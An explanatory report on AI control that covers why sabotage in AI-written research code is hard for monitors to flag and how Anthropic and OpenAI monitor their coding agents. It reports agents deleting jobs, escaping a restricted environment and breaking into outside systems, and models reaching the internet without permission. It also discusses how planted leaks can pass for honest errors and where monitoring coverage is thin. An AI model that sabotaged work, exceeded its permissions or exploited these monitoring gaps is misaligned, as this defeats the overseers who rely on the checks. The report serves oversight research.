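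The leak that is easiest to flag may therefore do the least damage. *scicode-lint* caught only 18% of cases where researchers reused the same test data, which lets them keep whatever scores best. It caught none of the cases where training and test data overlapped. Choosing the best seed is even harder to see in code. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, and any seed is legitimate. A diff that changes `seed = 7` to `seed = 3` looks the same whether someone picked the number at random or tried ten seeds and kept the best.

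### Choices that experts would defend

Researchers can usually answer a question in more than one acceptable way. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 73 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. No two teams made the same major decisions or got the same numbers. The organisers catalogued the decisions in detail but could explain less than 2.6% of the variation in the results.

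AI models disagree in a similar way. For *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses on ten years of stock-market data. To test a hypothesis about market efficiency, some agents measured efficiency by how well one price movement predicts the next. The direction of the typical result depended on whether they kept the measure's plus or minus sign, with a median change of +1.6% a year under one choice and -0.6% under the other.

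In code, that choice can be a single call to an absolute-value function. A monitor that flagged the call would be flagging an accepted method. Written reviews by other AI agents left the spread of results almost unchanged.

A bad motive behind such a choice is also hard to detect. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) told some AI analysts that a hypothesis was implausible and others to search for an analysis that supported it. An AI auditor then read the full record of each run and rejected invalid analyses. It rejected 57% of runs by analysts told most strongly to find support, and 23% of runs by analysts given neutral instructions. In the two-curve model, this difference corresponds to a d of only 0.9.

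The most determined analysts reported support for the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than the sceptical ones, depending on the dataset. Some of this difference remained among the runs the auditor approved. The auditor judged whether each analysis was valid, so a monitor that looked for motives might do somewhat better.

Innocent behaviour can also look like cheating. Luo and colleagues had an automated research system choose four of 20 datasets to test its method on. In 82% of its selections, it took the first four on the list, however the list was ordered. An auditor who saw one run in which those four happened to be easy could reasonably suspect cherry-picking.

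A second system did favour easy datasets. It chose from the easiest group 47% of the time when it could see the best earlier scores, and 18% of the time when it could not. Luo and colleagues could identify both habits because they ran each system 1,000 times under each condition, while an auditor usually sees an experiment once.

### Honest mistakes hide deliberate ones

Data leakage is a common honest mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of it from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, covered 648 papers in 30 fields. Three of the reviews on the list, which examined at least 100 papers each, found problems in 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers, 53 of 100 in neuropsychiatry and 156 of 171 in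 law. Reviewers tend to look where they expect problems, so these figures do not show how common leakage is in research as a whole.

AI models make honest mistakes too. After excluding obvious false alarms, *ML2B* (2025) reports possible leakage in about 4% of 2,520 AI-written machine-learning programs. In *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a codebase written entirely by AI, roughly one in four or five model responses contained an error.

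These rates affect what a company can learn from a confirmed fault. Suppose the company's 10,000 weekly changes are all to experiment code, and an untrusted model plants leaks in 10 of them. If 4% of the honest changes also contain leaks, there are about 400 accidental leaks and 10 planted ones. The chance that any one leak is deliberate is 10 in 410, or 2.4%.

Now suppose the model plants fixed passwords in 10 changes to login code, and one honest change in 10,000 contains a password left over from testing. The chance that a change with a fixed password is deliberate is then 10 in 11, or 91%. Both rates for honest changes are rough, since the 4% comes from whole programs and the one in 10,000 is invented.

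A company that finds a planted password has good reason to withdraw the model, but a planted leak will probably pass for a mistake, so the company could catch the model planting leaks many times without serious consequences for the model.

Errors that push results in the same direction across many changes are stronger evidence of sabotage than a single error, but honest errors can also lean towards one conclusion. Leakage nearly always makes a classifier look better, and people check disappointing results more carefully than pleasing ones. The chance that eight honest errors all push the same way can therefore be higher than the 1 in 128 expected if each direction were equally likely.

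### Nobody knows the right answer beforehand

People test a program by comparing what it does with what it should do. Programmers call the source of the right answer an oracle. A login check has a simple oracle, because it should accept only the account's own password. But researchers often have no oracle for an experiment, because they are running it to find out the right answer.

In *Testing Scientific Software*, Kanewala and Bieman (2018) reviewed 62 studies and identified this oracle problem as one of the main obstacles to testing scientific programs. A small fault can change the output without causing a crash, and the new output may look just as plausible. Some scientists believed they had to revise their physics model before discovering that the problem was a small fault in the code.

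In *The T-Experiments*, Hatton (1997) measured how far such faults can spread. Nine companies had independently written software to process seismic data, which geologists use to look for oil and gas. Hatton ran the same data through all nine packages with the same settings. Their results agreed to about six significant figures at the start of processing and only about one at the end.

Disagreement between packages grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code, according to an abstract reprinted in It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021). No single package was responsible, since different ones were furthest from the rest at different stages. The differences were large enough to affect where a company might drill. The software is now more than 30 years old, but the experiment shows how long faults can remain in programs that professionals use every day.

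Even answers that experts prepare for a test can be wrong. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and Huang, 2026) corrected a widely used set of research-level coding problems by adding missing details and repairing the grading. The accuracy of twelve leading models on the subproblems rose from 45-60% to 84-98%. A monitor that relied on the original answers would have flagged many correct programs.

Researchers can often say how an output should change even if they don't know what it should be. If the AI system in the averaging example attempted ten more tasks and failed them all, its true average would fall from 0.54 to 0.49, but the faulty function would still report 0.90. A tester who added ten failures would notice the problem without knowing the system's true score.

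A similar check exposes some kinds of leakage. If researchers shuffle all the labels before the experiment starts, there is nothing to learn, and a sound experiment gives an AUC of about 50%. Leaks that use test labels or copies of test cases, which are among the most damaging, push the AUC higher. The check would miss other leaks, such as fitting the scaler on all the data or training a forecasting model on data from after the forecast date.

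Mathematics offers further checks for simulations of physical systems. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) describes an AI agent that applies them to AI-written code. Across 134 test cases, the agent reduced silent failures from 42% to 1.5%. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) likewise recommends numerical checks that can be justified independently of the AI-written code. Experiments on AI models rarely have such exact theory behind them, so fewer of these checks apply.

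### What it costs to run an experiment again

A company could also run an experiment with and without a flagged change and compare the results. But training an AI model involves random choices, so results vary from run to run, and one run of each version would not be enough.

Let σ be the standard deviation of this variation and δ the distortion that the bug causes. If the company runs each version n times, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is:

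```
standard error = σ × √(2 / n)
```

Suppose the company accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The distortion then has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives:

```
n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)²
  ≈ 15.7 × (σ / δ)²
```

| Distortion compared with the run-to-run spread | Runs of each version | Total runs |
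|---|---|---|
| Equal | 16 | 32 |
| Half | 63 | 126 |
| A quarter | 252 | 504 |
| A tenth | 1,570 | 3,140 |

A distortion half as large costs four times as much to detect. If one run costs $160, detecting a distortion of half the spread costs about $20,000. Checking all 200 changes in the weekly audit queue this way would cost about $4 million.

The results would still need interpretation. If 194 of the 200 changes were harmless and had no effect on the result, about ten would still appear to affect it by chance. Many good changes, such as bug fixes, also alter the result. The comparison can show that two versions differ, but not which one is right.

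Some checks take much less computation. Comparing the two versions of the averaging function on saved results takes a single calculation, because nothing varies between runs. Where the experiment has to run again, using the same data split and random seed for both versions can remove part of the variation. Sharma could measure very small effects partly because both versions used the same splits. Bugs that act during training and have small effects take a lot of computation to check.

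### Replication and written plans

A team that writes its own code from the same description is less likely to repeat a bug than one that reruns the original code. Hatton reported obvious disagreements to the developers of several packages. Each time, they found a fault that had been there for a while, and correcting it removed the disagreement.

Anyone who repeats a piece of research well can see whether the original result was distorted. Security has no close equivalent to this check, because two login systems can behave identically in every test even if one contains a backdoor. Replication can also wait months if nobody has relied on the result yet, while a backdoor can do its damage within seconds.

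With AI, some replications take little work. Gao and Xiao built a system that reproduced the original estimates of ten published studies from their shared data and code. It then ran alternative analyses that a separate agent had judged valid before seeing any results. The main findings kept their direction and remained statistically significant in 0% to 78% of these analyses, depending on the finding. The papers mostly did not mention the choices that could overturn their findings.

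Replication took hours of agent time and tens of dollars per paper. But these studies analysed existing data, whereas repeating a large training run costs about as much as the original. A replication by a related model is less independent than one by a different team, because related models miss some of the same errors.

A written plan also helps by turning some matters of judgement into rules. If an experiment's plan specifies that a failed task counts as zero, the change to the averaging function breaks a rule that existed before the code, as the login diff does. Hatton's results suggest that exact descriptions matter. The packages disagreed two to seven times as much on methods that each company had adapted for itself as on methods with a published mathematical definition.

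Vague research questions have a similar effect. In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) argues that the 73 teams studying immigration were testing several hypotheses rather than one. The teams could choose how to measure immigration and which of six measures of support for social policy to use. A plan that specified one measure of each would have ruled out many of the choices on which the teams differed.

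Kapoor and Narayanan propose a form on which researchers explain why their experiment has no leakage. They tested it on four studies that claimed complex models could predict civil wars better than a simple statistical method. All four had leakage, and correcting it eliminated the complex models' advantage. According to the Princeton University page, nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers, but the form would have exposed each one. Researchers can still make false claims on the form, so someone has to compare the answers with the code. If an untrusted model ran the experiment, a person or a trusted model should fill in the form.

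Plans also leave things out. The models that Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested struggled most with mismatches where a step appeared in the code but not in the paper, and a short plan would omit many more steps. Small departures from a plan are also often innocent. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists complained that AI reviewers exaggerated minor differences between code and text, and one pointed out that such differences arise naturally over the lifetime of a paper.

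### Which research bugs are hard to flag

Some security flaws are as subtle as any research bug, including the OpenBSD flaw that most of the small models in Fort's test failed to explain. But a person who suspects a security flaw can often prove it by attacking a test copy of the system. If a research bug is a questionable choice of method, there may be no comparable way to settle whether the choice was wrong.

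Many research bugs are not of this kind. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, planted seven faults in a finished project, each in its own copy. Seven models graded each copy three times, using a rubric under which simulated data could reduce the whole mark to zero. Six of the seven models gave zero to the copy that presented random numbers as real measurements.

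In another copy, Alexander removed an adjustment for latitude that the paper still claimed to make. The average mark fell only from 95% to 90%, and four of the models deducted three points or less. The marks measured overall quality rather than suspicion, so the models may have noticed the fault but deducted little for it. Still, the contrast is consistent with the difference between breaking a stated rule and weakening an analysis.

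AI reviewers can also find faults that take some knowledge of the data to notice. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes errors that human reviewers had missed, in code that ran without errors but computed the wrong quantity. Some programs loaded data in reverse date order. Others assumed 365 trading days in a year, when there are about 252.

| Research bug | What would expose it | Difficulty for a monitor reading diffs |
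|---|---|---|
| Invented data | A rule against it and access to the code | Low |
| Wrong date order or units | Basic knowledge of the data | Low to moderate |
| Fitting the scaler on all the data | A standard list of known faults | Low, but usually harmless |
| Leaving failed tasks out of an average | The plan, or the code that records failures | Low with this information, high without it |
| Keeping the best of several seeds | Records of the other runs | High |
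| A small distortion during training | Many reruns or an independent replication | High |
| An accepted method chosen for its result | A plan written beforehand, or results from the alternatives | Very high |

More context makes the averaging bug much easier to flag but helps less with the case in the last row, because the monitor could understand every line and still have no reason to call the method wrong. If the plan left the choice of method open, the company would have to run the alternatives to find out how much the result depends on that choice.

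## How AI companies screen their own AI-written code

Anthropic and OpenAI both use models to read their coding agents' sessions as well as their pull requests. A session is everything the agent does while working on a task, including the commands it runs, the files it edits and often its written reasoning. If an agent runs an experiment with ten random seeds and keeps the best result, its diff may show only the chosen seed, but the session record would show all ten runs.

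### Anthropic's session monitor in February 2026

Anthropic's staff mostly use a tool called Claude Code to have Claude edit files and run commands. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* describes a monitor that looked for harmful or unauthorised actions in Claude Code sessions. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.5, one release behind Opus 4.6, the model staff used most. It covered more than 90% of employees. The rest had opted out, for example because they worked with private user data.

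The monitor checked at least 10% of code edits and commands for the employees it covered. Each check also included everything the agent had done earlier in the session, so the monitor reviewed more than 10% of all actions. If Anthropic chose the checks at random, a session with 30 edits and commands had a 96% chance of at least one check, and an action followed by 20 others had an 89% chance of appearing in at least one check. The monitor could still miss a single harmful step in a long record.

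The monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, removed common kinds of false alarm and summarised the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

The researcher read 20 transcripts, or 0.2% of the 10,000 flags. Those 20 were a larger share of the flags that survived the filter, but Anthropic doesn't say how many did. If one of the 10,000 flags were real sabotage, a random selection of 20 would have a 0.2% chance of including it, so the system depends on the filter and the summaries to direct the researcher to the right transcripts.

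### Anthropic's recall tests

Anthropic tested the monitor on four sets of sessions that contained harmful actions. The last column shows the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, which is wide for the smaller tests.

| Test sessions | Share caught | Lowest plausible catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle attacks in artificial sessions | 91% of 187 | 86% |
| Simple attacks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the UK's AI Security Institute | 100% of 37 | 90% |
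| Attacks from researchers working with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation | 98% of 46 | 88% |
| Real sessions that people edited to add harmful actions | 5 of 5 | 48% |

These tests were probably easier than catching sabotage in real use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model than the monitor, wrote the results of the agent's commands in the first set. Another old model wrote the attacks in the second set. In real use, the monitor reviewed the work of a model newer than itself.

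The five edited sessions were the most realistic, but five is too few to estimate a catch rate. The people who edited them also did not revise the attacks after seeing what a monitor caught. A capable model that wanted to cause harm might think about how its actions would look to a monitor.

The tests, which Anthropic calls an early pilot, did not include the filter. If the filter wrongly removed one real attack in ten, a catch rate of 91% would fall to 82% before any person saw a transcript. The four results also omit a false positive rate. In real use, neither the monitor nor employees found any action that would have contributed significantly to a catastrophe, so nearly all of the 10,000 weekly flags were false alarms or minor problems.

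### Pull requests and research code

Anthropic used a separate monitor, also based on Opus 4.5, to check pull requests for common errors, obvious security flaws and differences between what a change was meant to do and what it did. People also reviewed code before it was merged into the shared codebases. Automated tests checked some security rules, such as the rule that certain pairs of machines must not be able to exchange data.

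The pull-request monitor mainly covered infrastructure code, because researchers merged their code into the main codebase less consistently. Human review before merging also covered only some research code. The faults that are hardest to recognise in a diff were common in research code, which was less likely to reach the monitor.

The session monitor partly filled this gap because it read edits whether or not anyone merged them. It could also see experiments that the agent ran but left out of its results. But Anthropic did not separately report how well the monitor caught research bugs, so the 91% catch rate may not apply to them.

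Anthropic may have relaxed its rule on human review since then, because the process that Clinton describes lets automated reviewers approve less sensitive changes.

### What had changed by August

Anthropic's next company-wide report came out in August 2026 and covered events up to mid-July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the report, describes two monitors that check Anthropic's internal use of Claude. One is based on Opus 4.6 and reads only what the working model writes, including its reasoning. It covers all of the model's output from Anthropic's common agent tools.

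The other monitor is based on Opus 4.8 and also reads what the working model was responding to. It checks 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, but well under 1% of most other traffic. About half of the text processed by agent tools reaches this monitor at some point.

A second stage removes false alarms and passes about 50 sessions a week to researchers, up from 20 in February. The share of Claude's work that people read may still have fallen, because Claude was writing much more code than in February.

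The gap in ability between the monitors and the strongest models also grew. By July, Anthropic was using Mythos 5 and a slightly stronger internal model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company does not plan to release the stronger model. Thezvi describes the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, as several release cycles' worth of progress. The February recall tests provide little evidence of how well Opus 4.6 would catch an attack by a model that much stronger.

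The automatic monitoring still did not cover some employees and some work on sensitive systems. In one case, an unmonitored agent deleted many computing jobs, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

### The case for catching at least one attempt

Anthropic argues that a model would have to plan and try harmful actions many times to cause a catastrophe, and that its monitors would probably catch at least one attempt. The figures above give a rough idea of how strong this argument is. If the monitor checks half of all harmful actions and flags 91% of those it checks, and people recognise the harm in half of the flagged cases, the company stops about 23% of attempts. Its chance of stopping at least one of five attempts is then about 72%.

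If all five attempts happen in the same kind of traffic, the monitor might check all of them or none, and the chance falls to about 48%. Wider coverage would then help more than a better monitor, because even a perfect monitor cannot flag attempts it doesn't check.

Another reason to doubt the argument, according to Thezvi, is that the signs of a serious attempt might resemble the lesser misbehaviour that Anthropic already sees and tolerates, so a person could read a transcript containing those signs without recognising what they meant.

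### Outside reviews of Anthropic's claims

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims, received unredacted versions of the *Sabotage Risk Report*. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the 11 February version, and METR also reviewed a version that Anthropic shared on 3 March. METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. It thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but found some supporting arguments weak and wanted more analysis in places.

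METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a similar review of an earlier Anthropic report. These reviews assess Anthropic's reasoning and evidence but do not provide a new measurement of the monitor's catch rate.

In February and March, a METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. In April, Anthropic said it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring.

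The August figures have had less outside scrutiny. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an external review of the report, had not requested one, according to thezvi.

### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of its strongest models, to read its coding agents' sessions after they ended. According to SecurityBrief, no real conversation in five months reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

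The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they had not. This check is useful because the reports came from real work. But employees had noticed these cases, so the result provides little evidence about sabotage subtle enough to go unnoticed by both the employee and the monitor.

In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described an additional monitor for a model that could work on its own for very long periods. A series of actions can have an unacceptable result even if each action looks harmless, so the monitor reads the whole session as it develops. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue.

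OpenAI tested this monitor by recreating a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything the new ones missed to be low-severity. The comparison is inexact because the model did not always repeat its earlier actions.

### Four layers of checks

OpenAI expanded the system again after a serious security incident in July. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it acknowledges that the earlier monitoring had missed some training and other use of models with tools. By October, the system covered all internal use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, as well as training and evaluation runs for the most capable models, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*.

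OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) divides the automated checks into four layers:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity |
| 1: model reviewer | A model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools |
| 2: investigative agent | An agent can read the full history and run code to examine the evidence |
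| 3: automated investigation | For sensitive work, the system compares the transcript with other records, such as network logs |

The early layers use little computing power and produce more false alarms. The later ones examine fewer cases in more depth before the system alerts a person. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, though the figure varies widely with the type of work.

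The probes could miss unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so OpenAI also sends the model reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear. OpenAI can use this sample to estimate how much the probes miss. If the later layers found three real problems in the sample, the probes would probably have missed about 60 in total. The estimate would still leave out problems that the model reviewer also missed.

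Coding sessions skip the probes and go straight to the model reviewer. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the reviewer checks each session whenever the agent finishes a response or summarises earlier work to free up space. OpenAI also audits samples of current traffic and tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

METR and Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, examined OpenAI's AI monitoring system as it stood on 21 July and found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed them in the safeguards it uses, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

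### How the systems compare with trusted monitoring

The table compares the two systems with trusted monitoring in its pure form, which neither company uses.

| | Pure form | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Trusted and usually weaker than the writer | Older models, some well behind the strongest by July | One of its strongest models in March |
| Material | Every diff | Sessions, many of them sampled, and pull requests | All coding sessions and pull requests |
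| Route to people | Highest scores, up to the audit budget | Flags that survive a filter | Alerts that survive several checks |
| Timing | Before merging | Sessions after the action, pull requests before merging | Sessions after each turn, pull requests during review |

Anthropic's approach is closer than OpenAI's to pure trusted monitoring because its monitors are older than the models they check. Its researchers also read a roughly steady number of sessions each week, much like an audit budget. OpenAI uses a strong monitor and accepts the risk that it will collude with the model it checks.

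A session gives the monitor more evidence than a diff because it includes the agent's reasoning and commands that leave no trace in the code. It is also much longer, so the monitor has to find the important step among hundreds of routine ones. Anthropic and OpenAI use both. A company could also raise a pull request's suspicion score if the session that produced it looked suspicious, but neither company describes doing this.

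### Checks before and after an action

A monitor that reads a session afterwards can still stop a harmful code change that is waiting for approval, but it cannot undo a command that has already deleted files or sent a password to an outsider. The delay before someone responds therefore matters much more for commands than for code changes awaiting approval.

In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. If the alert is among the most urgent, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. This rule is stricter than one that lets work continue until someone proves harm, but an agent could still run for about an hour after the system detects the activity.

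OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new monitors in place. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their restricted environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI improved the monitors in response to this incident, so the replay is weaker evidence than a new case would be.

In September, a model in training reached the internet without permission. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today.

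Problems that monitoring misses can take months to find. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a mass review of old transcripts found a January incident only in August.

Some checks happen before the AI acts. Claude Code usually requires the user's approval for commands that are not on their allowed list. Anthropic found this review weak, probably because users almost never see anything malicious and become less careful. Most users also let the tool change code and run simple commands without approval.

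An automatic monitor can review many harmless commands without fatigue. SecurityBrief reports that faster monitoring could eventually let OpenAI check actions before they happen. The agent would then have to wait for each check. At five seconds per check, 200 commands would add about 17 minutes to a session. A company could reduce the delay by checking only hard-to-reverse commands in advance and reviewing the rest afterwards.
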